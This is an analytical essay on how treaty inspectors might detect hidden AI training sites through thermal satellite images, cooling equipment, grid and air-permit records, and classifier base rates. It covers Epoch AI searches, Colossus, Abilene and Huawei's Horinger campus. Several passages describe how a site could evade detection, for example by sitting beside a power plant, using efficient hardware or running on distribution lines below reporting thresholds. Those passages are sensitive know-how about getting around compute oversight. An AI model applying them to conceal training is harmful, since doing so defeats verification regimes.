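In December 2025, SatVu released a thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas (SatVu, 2025). Rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards show up as separate warm areas. SatVu could tell which parts of the site were active and which were dormant, although an ordinary photograph would have shown the same equipment in both.

SatVu described the image as near-real-time, but it was about two years old. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reports that the company's first satellite, HotSat-1, took the picture before its camera failed in December 2023, after six months in orbit. SatVu had no working satellite when it published the image. It launched HotSat-2 in March 2026 and released the first HotSat-3 images in December, as SatNews' *SatVu Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as Thermal Demand Rises* (2026) reports. The company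 eventually wants enough satellites to image a site 20 times a day.

The image is also an easy test. SatVu didn't name the mine, but Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* notes that Riot Platforms' mine in Rockdale uses 700 MW. If that is the site, it draws fourteen times as much power as a 10²⁶ FLOP run on H100s. SatVu published no power estimate with the image, so there is none to check against the mine's metered electricity use. A bitcoin mine's heat also looks the same as an AI data centre's.

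Later images support the more modest use of telling whether a plant is running. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) reports that HotSat-2 photographed activity at a Cuban oil refinery two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude. SatVu also judged from a night image that the Gorgon gas plant in Australia was running at 50% of capacity. That estimate is closer to what a treaty inspector would want, but SatVu gave no operator's figure to check it against, and refineries and gas plants have much hotter parts than a data centre.

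### Can scientists measure data-centre heat from orbit?

The best peer-reviewed measurements were made at ground level. ASU News reports that David Sailor and two co-authors at Arizona State University drove cars fitted with fast temperature sensors around four data centres of 36 to 169 MW near Phoenix between June and October 2025. Air downwind was on average 0.7 to 0.9 °C warmer than air upwind, and at most about 2 °C warmer. The researchers detected the effect up to half a kilometre from the perimeter. A site of a few tens of megawatts therefore warms the surrounding air measurably, but an observer must be able to drive past both its upwind and downwind sides to detect this.

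There is much less evidence from orbit. A poster by Friedland and Holloway for HAQAST, a NASA applied-science team, includes a Landsat image from the first half of 2022 in which a data centre in Atlanta is visibly warmer than the structures around it. They present this as exploratory work. A large roof can also look warm because the sun has heated it.

*The data heat island effect*, a preprint by Marinoni, Lio' and colleagues (2026), reports a much larger effect. It compares satellite measurements of land surface temperature at more than 6,700 data-centre locations before and after each site opened, using data from 2004 to 2024 on a 500-metre grid. The surface became 2 °C warmer on average, and 9 °C warmer in the most extreme case. The average increase was 1 °C as far as 4.5 kilometres away. If waste heat could cause this much warming, free satellite data would be enough to find data centres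 all over the world.

Waste heat from data centres almost certainly can't keep the ground 1 °C warmer within 4.5 kilometres of 6,700 sites. Ground that is 1 °C warmer radiates about 5.5 watts more per square metre. A circle with a radius of 4.5 kilometres covers 64 square kilometres, so keeping it 1 °C warmer takes about 350 MW, even if the wind carries no heat away. For 6,700 sites, the total is more than 2,300 GW, which is roughly two thirds of all the electricity the world uses, while data centres use a few per cent at most.

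Andy Masley, a writer who often disputes claims about AI's environmental harm, argues that the warming comes from buildings replacing grass, and that waste heat could account for at most 1% of it. Chris Preist of the University of Bristol raised a similar question more cautiously, according to Futurism, and asked for research to separate the heat of computation from the heat of the building. The timing fits waste heat better, because Marinoni and colleagues see the jump in temperature when a site starts operating, months after builders clear the land and put on the roof. But the site releases too little waste heat to explain the jump. Coarse temperature maps may show that a large building has gone up, but they are weak evidence of whether anyone is computing inside it.

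### Cooling on other hardware

A 50 MW site has to remove 50 MW of heat whatever processors it uses, but the number of fans it needs depends on the coolant temperature. The heat a dry cooler removes is roughly proportional to the temperature difference between the water and the outside air. On a 35 °C day, the same fan can therefore remove about two and a half times as much heat from water at 60 °C (25 °C warmer than the air) as from water at 45 °C (10 °C warmer). Processors that tolerate hot water would thus need fewer fans, and an analyst who applied today's rules of thumb to the fan count would underestimate their power.

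Unconventional hardware could also need more cooling equipment than GPUs do. Many optical components drift as they warm up, and so do the memory cells in some analog processors. If a design needs cool water at a steady temperature, the operator has to install chillers where a GPU site might manage with dry coolers, and the chillers' compressors use more electricity. For a superconducting site, Epoch AI's first formula would greatly overestimate IT power, because most of the heat would come from the helium refrigeration rather than the computers. An estimate of facility power would be more accurate.

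The type of cooling equipment also depends on how much heat each cabinet gives off. Operators use cold plates and rows of large chillers to cool cabinets that draw 100 kilowatts. If a new processor gave off much less heat per cabinet, its owner could return to plain air cooling in a building like those of AWS, with no obvious fans outside, even if the site still drew tens of megawatts in total.

Going from watts to compute is the least reliable step, and it is already unreliable for conventional chips. Epoch AI usually can't see which chips a building contains. It infers them from what the owner is likely to have bought shortly before the building opened. The Omaha record shows how much depends on this. Epoch AI gives all five planned buildings the same IT power, but very different amounts of compute:

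| Omaha building | Start of operation | IT power | Compute added (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 | 79 MW | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 79 MW | 304,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 79 MW | 401,000 |

The fifth building would have ten times the compute of the first while using the same power, and so would produce about the same amount of heat. The difference comes entirely from newer versions of Google's own digital chips. Epoch AI can account for this because it has data on which chips Google owns and when they became available. An analyst would have no such data for a secret site with a processor that nobody sells openly.

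More efficient hardware would also need less cooling equipment. With a facility-level multiplier of ten, the 50 MW run would need 60 chiller fans instead of 600, and the site would fall below about 10 MW, the level under which Koopmanschap and Barten say cooling is less distinctive.

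## Grid connections, power plants, permits and construction

Builders install cooling equipment near the end of a project. By then the owner has bought land, asked a utility for electricity, applied for permits and put up a building, and each step has produced a record or physically changed the site. The records can show a site's planned power in megawatts long before it opens. However, utilities and public agencies in the host country hold these records, and a foreign state may be unable to read them and may have little reason to trust them.

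| Step | Who holds the record | When it appears | Can an outsider see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land purchase | Land registry | About two years or more before opening | Often in the US, but the buyer may use an unfamiliar company name |
| Request for grid power, load study | Utility, grid operator | Usually before construction | Rarely in detail |
| Air permit for generators or turbines | Environmental or health agency | Normally before installation | Usually in the US, less often elsewhere |
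| Clearing, foundations, frame, roof | Building department | Over a year or more | Yes, from a satellite |
| Substation | Utility | During the later building work | Yes, unless it is indoors |
| Commissioning | Owner, utility | Last | Partly, for example from warm equipment |

### Clearing and construction

A data centre normally takes 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, when engineers test the equipment and switch it on. The Federation of American Scientists lists the stages that an analyst can follow in overhead images: clearing, layout, foundations, steel frame, roof, cladding, and then the cooling equipment and substations. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images with 10-metre pixels, enough to show clearing and large buildings. Sharper images taken before the roof goes on may show the planned layout of the cabinet rows.

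The Federation tested this on a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where the developer Khazna planned 20 data halls of 5 MW each on 100,000 square metres. An image from 3 May 2024 already shows two fenced construction yards. Khazna announced the project on 15 October and said it had broken ground, which fits a Sentinel-2 image from the day before that shows disturbed earth.

Later announcements matched the images less well. On 21 April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows large areas without foundations. Builders still seemed to be laying concrete slabs in late May and June, and the frame was only nearing completion in August. The Federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna had first promised to start operating by the third quarter of 2025, but by April 2025 it expected to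 finish the initial phase in December 2026.

This is good evidence that satellite images can be used to check a developer's schedule, but much weaker evidence that they can be used to find a secret site. Nothing in the May 2024 image distinguishes the future data centre from any other building project, and the Federation itself considers such images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch.

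Knowing a data centre's rough location makes it much easier to find. Epoch AI had read that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, so it looked there for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings from an Amazon site in Indiana. On 3 December 2026 it estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, so the missing capacity isn't necessarily hidden.

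### The request for electricity

Before connecting to the grid, a large customer tells the utility how much power it wants, where and when. Engineers then model whether the existing lines and transformers can carry the load and how the grid would respond to a fault. Their study lists any new equipment the grid needs, with its cost and construction time. The resulting file is the best early record of a site's size, but it records requested capacity, and developers often request more than they will use. Some also send similar requests to several utilities.

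US rules for such requests are changing. In October 2025 the Department of Energy asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate power transmission, to consider standard procedures for loads above 20 MW. Its text was an advance notice, which FERC calls a "pre-proposal", so the 20 MW threshold never had legal force.

FERC has since suggested a higher threshold. In June 2026 it sent orders to six regional grid operators. One of them, *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), went to PJM, which runs the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest. It suggests treating a new customer as a "large load" if it has a peak load of at least 50 MW at a single site and connects at more than 69 kilovolts. According to the National Law Review, each operator may propose its own definition, and some commenters wanted a threshold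 as high as 250 MW.

Grid operators filed their proposals on 16 November (Howland, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, 2026). Comments are due in mid-December, according to RMI, an energy research organisation. There is still no final federal rule. The law firm White & Case notes that the original docket also stays open for possible action in regions without such grid operators.

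Most of Texas is on its own grid. Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, requires state regulators to set standards for new connections of 75 MW or more at one site, unless they find a lower threshold is necessary. Customers at or above the threshold must tell the utility if they are pursuing a substantially similar request elsewhere in Texas.

Outsiders will probably see only part of these files. FERC has told PJM either to publish a searchable list of the costs of grid upgrades for large loads, or to explain why its current rules are fair without one. A foreign analyst could read such a list, but it might not name the customer. The hourly forecasts and live measurements that FERC also wants would go only to the grid operator.

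### A register of computing sites

A separate set of rules comes closer to what a treaty inspector would want. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes grid reliability standards, is creating a category for the owners of large computing sites to help keep the grid stable. On 22 July 2026, for example, a routine disturbance caused data centres with a combined load of nearly 3.9 GW to switch unexpectedly to their own generators, according to PJM (2026).

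The draft definition in *NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026) covers buildings that mainly contain information technology for purposes including "artificial intelligence training". It doesn't depend on the kind of processor, so an optical or superconducting computer should count as much as a GPU. Under the draft, owners would report how much of the load is computing equipment and what they expect to use it for, and would update the data at least every 13 months. Only sites of 50 MW or more that connect at 100 kV or more would have to register.

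NERC's first criteria set a lower threshold, covering connections of 20 MW at 60 kilovolts with as little as 1 MW of computing load (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NERC Signals Rare Level 3 Alert on Large Loads and Data Centers*, 2026). The version of the standards that passed the final industry ballot in October applies from 50 MW (Walton, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, 2026). NERC sent a proposal to FERC in November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026).

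Proposals for New England and the central US would both set a 50 MW threshold for large loads (Headwaters Wire, *ISO New England files FERC proposal for large loads like data centers*, 2026; Howland, *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal*, 2026). The central US proposal also has a special category for large loads that include at least 25 MW of computing equipment.

| Rule | Power threshold | Voltage threshold | Status in early December 2026 |
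|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy notice | Above 20 MW | – | Pre-proposal, docket open |
| FERC order to PJM | 50 MW | Above 69 kV | Suggested definition, not final |
| ISO New England | 50 MW | Above 60 kV | Proposed, to start in June 2027 |
| MISO | Above 50 MW | – | Proposed |
| NERC register | 50 MW | 100 kV | Proposed |
| Texas Senate Bill 6 | 75 MW | – | Law |

### Records stop at a higher power than satellites do

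A 100-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 50 MW on H100s, which is the usual American threshold, but only 21 to 33 MW on GB200 chips. Ordinary chips have therefore already brought a run of this size below the level at which these rules would create a special record, without photonic or superconducting hardware.

The usual estimate is that satellites can detect facilities down to around 10 MW. An owner starting from 50 MW would need a facility-level multiplier of five to reach that limit, but only slightly more than one to drop out of the proposed register. The satellite estimate may be optimistic, because the Federation's methods are mainly for sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, and it warns that smaller data centres can occupy existing commercial buildings with no distinctive features. If a search has to start without a location, satellites could lose most of their advantage over records.

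The utility would still have a contract and a meter for a 30 MW site, and the town would probably have a building permit, but these records look much like those of a factory or a cold store. The site could also fall below the voltage thresholds. A typical American distribution line at 13.8 kilovolts and 600 amperes can carry about 14 MW, so two or three such lines from an existing utility substation could supply the whole site. It would then have no connection at 69 kilovolts and might not need a large substation of its own.

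### Substations and turbines at Colossus

The substation, often the largest piece of power equipment at a site, reduces the high voltage of the transmission line to a level the buildings can use. In the US it usually stands outdoors on a grey slab, with steel frames and box-like transformers. In China, according to Epoch AI, it is often inside a building, but the cables coming out remain visible.

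The Federation's second case study is Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis. In July 2024 the local utility published a satellite image marked with the locations of an existing 8 MW substation and a future 150 MW one. An image from October 2025 shows a third substation about the same size as the second, so the Federation inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. That agrees with the utility's May 2025 announcement that xAI had requested another 150 MW, for a total of 300 MW.

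This test was easy because the utility had supplied the comparison substation's rating and had already announced the answer. At an undeclared site, an analyst would have to guess the rating from the number and size of the transformers. Some of the capacity could also be spare or serve a neighbouring factory.

The same site shows how far permits can lag behind construction. According to the Federation, xAI had permits for 15 gas turbines, but aerial photographs from 31 March 2025 show many more, and the count by April was 35. The Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, commissioned the flight. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent ones. The Federation counted 12 in the satellite image from October.

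The Federation notes that a satellite could probably have provided the first count too. But residents already knew where the site was and had a permit to compare with the picture. Without the permit, a picture of 35 turbines would have shown only that somebody was generating a lot of electricity. An analyst relying on the permit alone would have underestimated the number of turbines by more than half.

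### What air permits reveal

Nearly every large data centre has backup diesel generators, which are subject to air-pollution rules. Epoch AI uses the air permits to find the number of generators and the capacity of each, and the applications often include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. Total generator capacity is often close to the site's peak power, but it is becoming a less reliable guide because some of the largest AI sites now have much less backup. A training run can restart from a saved copy after a power cut, so a secret site could operate without generators.

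American air rules count tons of pollutant instead of megawatts. Under the federal Clean Air Act, a site that could emit 100 US tons (about 91 tonnes) of nitrogen oxides a year generally needs a major-source operating permit, and the limit is lower in some polluted regions. Regulators have traditionally assumed that an emergency generator might run for 500 hours a year. At 6.4 grams per kilowatt-hour, a common emission limit for large diesel engines, each megawatt of backup could emit

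500 hours × 1,000 kW × 6.4 g/kWh = 3.2 tonnes a year,

so a site reaches the federal limit with about 28 MW of generators. Many state and local agencies also require simpler permits for much smaller sites. Air permits can therefore survive below the 50 MW of the grid proposals, at least in the US. Many other countries don't publish them.

### Generating power on site

An owner can build a power plant next to the computers to avoid a grid request. The proposed NERC register covers only sites supplied through the grid, so it would not include a site that never connects. FERC's suggested definition of a large load also excludes computers that share a grid connection with a generator, although FERC is dealing with those in a separate case.

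The owner then has to hide the power plant, which is harder in most respects. A simple gas turbine turns about 35% of its fuel energy into electricity, so supplying 50 MW takes

50 MW ÷ 0.35 ≈ 143 MW

of fuel. Almost all of that energy ends up as heat at the site, nearly three times as much as the computers and their cooling release on their own, and much of it leaves through exhaust stacks at several hundred degrees. The turbines would burn about 325,000 cubic metres of natural gas a day, which requires a pipeline. Diesel generators of 40% efficiency would need about 300,000 litres a day, or ten large road tankers. Turbines also need air permits in the US, though a government that runs a secret site could waive them.

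Computers are easier to hide beside an existing power plant, which already has cooling equipment and heavy transformers and is expected to give off heat. If a 1,000 MW nuclear plant sent 50 MW to computers inside its fence, it would deliver 5% less to the grid, which an outside observer could easily mistake for a routine reduction in output. The computers would still need a building, but an old turbine hall or workshop might do.

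Efficient hardware makes on-site power more attractive. If it cuts the whole facility's power use tenfold, the 50 MW run needs only 5 MW, which a few diesel generators in shipping containers could supply. They would burn about 30,000 litres of fuel a day, or one tanker load.

### Cross-checking at Abilene

Analysts compare several kinds of records because each can mislead. For the Stargate campus in Abilene, Epoch AI made six estimates, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building. The substations and gas turbines there are further evidence. Epoch AI chose a value of 147 MW, and the highest estimate is 29% above that.

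Agreement between estimates is stronger evidence when they come from independent sources. Crusoe, the campus's developer, published both the power capacity and the number of GPUs in its 2024 impact report, so estimates based on either figure depend on Crusoe's accuracy. A count of chillers from a satellite image is a better check, despite its larger error, because it doesn't rely on Crusoe's figures.

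Abilene is one of the best-documented AI sites, but estimates for a single building there still differ by up to 51 MW, enough to power a 10²⁶ FLOP training run on H100s. Cross-checking can confirm that a campus is roughly as large as its owner declares, but it can't rule out an extra training run of that size inside it.

### Watts and floor area

Most of these signs depend on how much power the site draws. If it draws less, its owner can request a smaller grid connection, build a smaller substation, and use fewer generators, less fuel and less cooling. Land clearing, foundations, the roof and most building permits depend on floor area instead.

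Ajman's planned 100 MW on 100,000 square metres comes to 1,000 watts per square metre. If new hardware did the same work in the same building with a tenth of the power, the site would draw 10 MW, or 100 watts per square metre, which is not unusual for a commercial building at peak demand. In the US, none of the large-load rules above would apply to a 10 MW site. Satellite images would still show the clearing, the foundations and a very large roof. But Epoch AI recognises data centres by the combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation, and all three would be much smaller or missing. The building would look more like a warehouse without loading bays.

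A training run doesn't necessarily need such a large building either. At 8 bits, a 100-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 8,300 GB200 chips, which fit into 115 cabinets of 72 chips. Each cabinet is about 0.6 metres wide and 1.07 metres deep, so together they cover about 74 square metres. Even with ten times that area for aisles, pumps and network equipment, the hall would be smaller than many supermarkets, and the chillers and transformers outside could take up more room than the computers. Less compact processors would need a larger hall, which could be easier to spot during construction even if it drew less power.

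## The smallest facility that can be found

The claim that satellites can find sites above about 10 MW rests on a single experiment. In 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published *Data Center Classifier*, a program that uses satellite images to determine whether a site is a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten, who build on this work, report that the program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its test. It missed four smaller ones, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. A note describes one of the 0.5 MW sites as a small university cluster.

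### How much one test can prove

Those four were the only sites below 10 MW in the test, so it included nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW. The smallest detectable facility could be anywhere in that range, and 10 MW is a round number at its upper end. The difference matters because a 100-day run on H100s would reach about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 3.2 MW and 2 × 10²⁵ at 10 MW, and the latter is roughly the training compute of GPT-4.

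Four sites is also a very small sample. A program that recognises half of all small data centres would still miss all four one time in 16. The perfect score above 10 MW is harder to judge, because Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many sites it covers. If there were ten, a program that misses a quarter of all large data centres would still find all ten about one time in 18. If there were 50, a perfect score would be good evidence that the program misses no more than about 6% of large data centres.

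They don't give the false-positive rate either, the share of other buildings that the program wrongly labels as data centres. This is a serious gap, because a program that called every large building a data centre would also have a perfect score above 10 MW.

Koopmanschap and Barten list their dependence on a single analysis among the paper's limitations. They think it is enough to show that detection is possible at 10 MW, but not that smaller sites are safe from detection, since analysts could try harder and intelligence agencies may have better methods than they publish. I think the 10 MW result is limited too, because any test of this kind has to use data centres that somebody has already located. Recognising one in a picture is much easier than searching a country for it, so the test shows that a program can recognise a 10 MW site, but not that a search would find it.

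### From 100,000 chips to 100

Cooling equipment gives a physical reason to expect a detection floor near 10 MW. Scher and Thiergart warn that data centres may be hard to tell from other industrial buildings in satellite images, and suggest that cooling could be the main difference. Koopmanschap and Barten examine the cooling equipment at progressively smaller sites to find the size at which it stops being unusual. The table adds an estimate for 100,000 chips, scaled up from the chillers at Abilene.

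| H100-equivalents | Power at 1,000 W per chip | Power at 1,500 W per chip | Typical cooling | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 150 MW | About 75 Abilene-size chillers, if air-cooled | Other data centres, heavy industry |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 15 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very large buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 1.5 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices |
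| 100 | 0.1 MW | 0.15 MW | Two to six small indoor units with outdoor condensers | Almost any commercial building |

A facility with 10,000 chips has unusually large cooling equipment for the size of its building. The computers fit into roughly 2,000 square metres, but large cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of tall towers beside a small building is suspicious. Denser hardware increases the mismatch, since 10 MW of GB200 cabinets and their aisles need only about 350 square metres.

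A 15 MW site doesn't have to use cooling towers, though. It could instead use seven or eight air-cooled chillers like those at Abilene. That is a lot for a small building, but hospitals use the same type of machine. The change at 10 MW is probably more gradual than it looks in the table.

A facility with 1,000 chips may have a few air-cooled chillers on a pad or roof, which is ordinary. With 100 chips, the whole computer fits into a 12-metre container, and its condensers look like those of any air-conditioning system of the same capacity. Aircraft and drones can photograph details of a few centimetres and can shoot from an angle, but that doesn't help much if the equipment is the same as ordinary cooling equipment. The host country can also refuse to let them fly over.

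Koopmanschap and Barten's power figures are somewhat low. They equate 10,000 H100s with 10 MW, but the Nvidia server in the data sheet they cite holds eight H100s and draws up to 10.2 kW, or 1,275 watts per chip before cooling. At the 1,500 watts per chip used for the H100 baseline, 10,000 chips draw 15 MW, and a 10 MW site holds only about 6,700. A 10,000-chip site is therefore easier to find than they assume.

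Deliberate concealment would make all of these sites harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

### Which treaty limits the floor can support

Whether 10 MW is low enough depends on what a treaty prohibits. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the limits in several proposals, which differ by a factor of a thousand. Reaching the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 0.5 MW for 100 days on H100s. A 2025 proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues for a "pause button" sets the limit at 10²⁵ FLOP, which takes 5 MW over the same period. Satellites that can only detect sites of 10 MW or more would miss a site just large enough to break either limit in that time.

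*A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* both prohibit training above 10²⁷ FLOP, which takes 500 MW. *A Narrow Path* also limits a site's computing speed to 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, and *Keep the Future Human* limits it to 10²⁰. At the H100's rated 16-bit speed, those limits correspond to about 10,000 chips (15 MW) and 100,000 chips (150 MW). All three power figures are above the floor, although 15 MW is only just above it.

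Newer chips eliminate this margin. A 10 MW site running GB200 chips with 8-bit numbers could perform nearly 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, more than Meta used to train Llama 3 405B.

### Counting the look-alikes

The number of similar sites grows quickly as the power threshold falls. In *Compute at Scale* (2023), Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, with 70% confidence, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. They gave no figure for 1 MW, but if the count grows by the same factor with each tenfold reduction in power, the middles of those two ranges imply a factor of about five and around 3,400 data centres above 1 MW.

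Pilz and Heim thought their count above 10 MW was probably too low, partly because it missed Chinese sites. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that China had 633 "hyperscale and large" data centres in 2023, which supports their view. Chinese officials usually define a large data centre as one with at least 3,000 standard racks of 2.5 kilowatts each, which is 7.5 MW of IT power, or roughly 10 MW for the whole facility. By that definition, China alone would have had nearly half as many sites of this size as the upper end of the worldwide estimate, although some of the racks may have been empty.

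The 451 Research database lists more than 13,000 data centres up to early 2026, including cryptocurrency mines, according to Bordelon of Princeton University Library. This newer count fits the range for sites above 0.1 MW. The number of sites above 10 MW has almost certainly grown since 2023, given how much AI companies have built.

These counts include only places labelled as data centres, but an analyst looking at a roof also has to consider other buildings with similar equipment. According to the US Energy Information Administration's 2018 survey, the US had about 5.9 million commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the same survey as finding that 3% had central chillers and 43% had packaged air-conditioning units. So about 180,000 buildings had equipment like that of a 1,000-chip site, and about 2.5 million had equipment like that of a 100-chip site.

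### Why false alarms take over

Suppose a country about the size of the United States has ten secret AI sites. An analyst's program detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the buildings that resemble them. We assume there are 1,000 such buildings at 10 MW, including ordinary data centres, and use the American building counts for the smaller sizes.

| Size of the secret sites | Similar buildings | False alarms | Secret sites found | Chance that an alarm is real |
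|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 1,000 | 10 | 9 | 47% |
| 1 MW | 180,000 | 1,800 | 9 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 MW | 2.5 million | 25,000 | 9 | 0.04% |

The program is equally good in every row, and finds nine of the ten sites each time. But to find them, inspectors would have to visit 19 buildings at 10 MW and more than 1,800 at 1 MW. To limit false alarms to ten at 1 MW, the program could wrongly flag only one building in 18,000. In practice it would probably get worse at smaller sizes, because the differences it relies on become fainter.

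Accuracy, the share of images a program labels correctly, is a poor measure of how well it finds secret sites. If there were ten such sites among 5.9 million buildings, a program that never flagged anything would be more than 99.999% accurate. Buskirk (2016), in *Identifying Data Centers from Satellite Imagery*, used accuracy to tune an early classifier.

A follow-up check can remove many of the false alarms. Baker and colleagues think satellite images are most useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest adding electricity records, since a building that looks normal may still draw an unusual amount of power. If the records had the same error rates as the images and the two sources' errors were unrelated, the 1,800 false alarms at 1 MW would fall to 18, and eight of the ten secret sites would remain on the list.

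The two methods' mistakes are probably correlated. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the methods as independent, but hospitals, hotels and supermarkets appear on both their list of buildings with similar chillers and their list of buildings with a similar constant load. Both methods could easily flag a supermarket that runs its refrigeration day and night. The utility also has to cooperate. Sensors that pick up the vibration or noise of compressors and fans might help confirm a suspicion at this stage, but they can't be used to search a country because somebody has to place them near the suspected building.

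### How much a public search has found

Epoch AI's database is the best evidence from an actual search. In November 2025 it covered an estimated 15% of the AI computing capacity that chip makers had delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By September 2026 it covered 44%, across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The December estimate is 46%.

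Tripling the coverage in a year is impressive for researchers working mostly from public sources. But the percentage is a share of compute, not of buildings, and a few enormous campuses hold much of the compute. Pilz and Heim estimated that in 2023 there were already several times as many data centres above 10 MW as the 86 sites in the database, though most of those data centres weren't for AI.

The search also doesn't test Clymer's 10 MW floor. Epoch AI usually starts from company announcements, news, social media posts or other databases, not from satellite images. It sometimes finds sites by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in an Ohio business park, its researchers came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby. Epoch AI acknowledges that it may miss obscure data centres, and that many sites below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of compute.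 A search like this may therefore start to miss sites at about 100 MW, ten times Clymer's floor.

Researchers can trace a chip's owner more easily than its location. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had attributed 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips, or 78%, to a company, while its map of sites covered only 15%. An investigator who knows the owner knows whom to ask, but a company with a million chips may keep them in dozens of places.

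### Horinger and the search in China

Epoch AI's coverage is mostly American, so its study of a Huawei campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is a useful test of its methods outside the United States. For *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) bought high-resolution satellite images and applied Epoch AI's cooling model. Four buildings had dense cooling equipment, enough for 286 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the part already in operation at 170 MW and projects 351 MW in early 2028.

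The images also showed which buildings were running. One showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, from 18 August 2026, some fans had coloured "ghosts". A satellite camera records different colours at slightly different moments, so a moving fan blade appears in a different place in each colour. Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* cites these ghosts as evidence that one building in the campus's South zone is operating.

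Estimating the compute was much harder. Cottier and Bye inferred the chips from Huawei's sales, assuming each chip went into service four months after its sale. They estimate that the campus has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s. The 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, so the top of the range is nearly four times the bottom even after a close study of a known site.

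Huawei's chips are less efficient than the best foreign ones, so a site that uses them draws more power for the same compute and is easier to spot. At Horinger's ratio of power to compute, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about 21 MW of IT power. At the ratio for Google's Omaha campus, which Epoch AI puts at 237 MW and 199,000 H100-equivalents, they would need about 12 MW.

Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-centre hubs broadly and looked closely at several of the largest candidates. Only two other sites, VNET's in Ulanqab and another of Huawei's in Wuhu, seemed likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. This suggests that a foreign team can find the largest Chinese sites in known hubs, but it is much weaker evidence about the rest of the country. Horinger held only about 11% of the 910C chips that Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026. Even if the other two sites each held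 as many, about two thirds of the chips would be elsewhere.

Official figures don't show how much is missing. People's Daily Online's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026) puts Inner Mongolia's computing capacity at 363,000 petaflops in August 2026, or 3.63 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. If that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 367,000 H100s, and Horinger accounts for 22% of it. If it is for 8-bit arithmetic, Horinger's share would be 44%. The figure may also include ordinary servers.

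Horinger's North zone shows how much this kind of search depends on today's hardware. Its three-storey buildings are nearly identical to those in the other zones but have far fewer cooling towers, and one has no visible cooling equipment. Cottier and Bye left these buildings out as unlikely to contain powerful AI chips. That is a sensible inference for Huawei's current processors, but a building full of processors that needed a tenth of the power could have just as little visible cooling equipment.

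## Telling AI training from other uses of electricity

A site that draws a lot of power may not contain computers, and if it does, they may never train a model. Satellite images and grid records can reveal a large load and usually whether it consists of computers, but not what the computers are doing. Epoch AI often can't find out even who uses a data centre, because companies keep many of their rental deals secret.

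| Evidence | Is there a large load? | Is it computing? | Is it training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substation, grid connection, waste heat | Yes | No | No |
| Chillers and generators beside a compact building | Yes | Usually | No |
| Power readings every 15 minutes | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Power readings many times a second | Yes | Often | Sometimes |
| Sensors inside the building | Yes | Yes | Yes, if inspectors can trust them |

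### Bitcoin mines and other large users

Bitcoin mines are the hardest sites to tell from AI data centres, because from the outside both can be warehouses or rows of containers full of hot computers. The chips in a mine cannot train AI. They can only guess at the answers to numerical puzzles, and a correct answer earns the owner new coins.

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), which compiles national electricity statistics, identified 137 American cryptocurrency mines for *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024). It knew the maximum power of only 101 of them, which averaged about 100 MW each. Their combined 10,275 MW could supply about 200 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s. The EIA found the mines mainly through news articles, company reports and internet searches, because it couldn't pick them out among millions of electricity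 customers. It planned a compulsory survey for 2024 but discontinued it. The Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* still lists better tracking only as an option for Congress.

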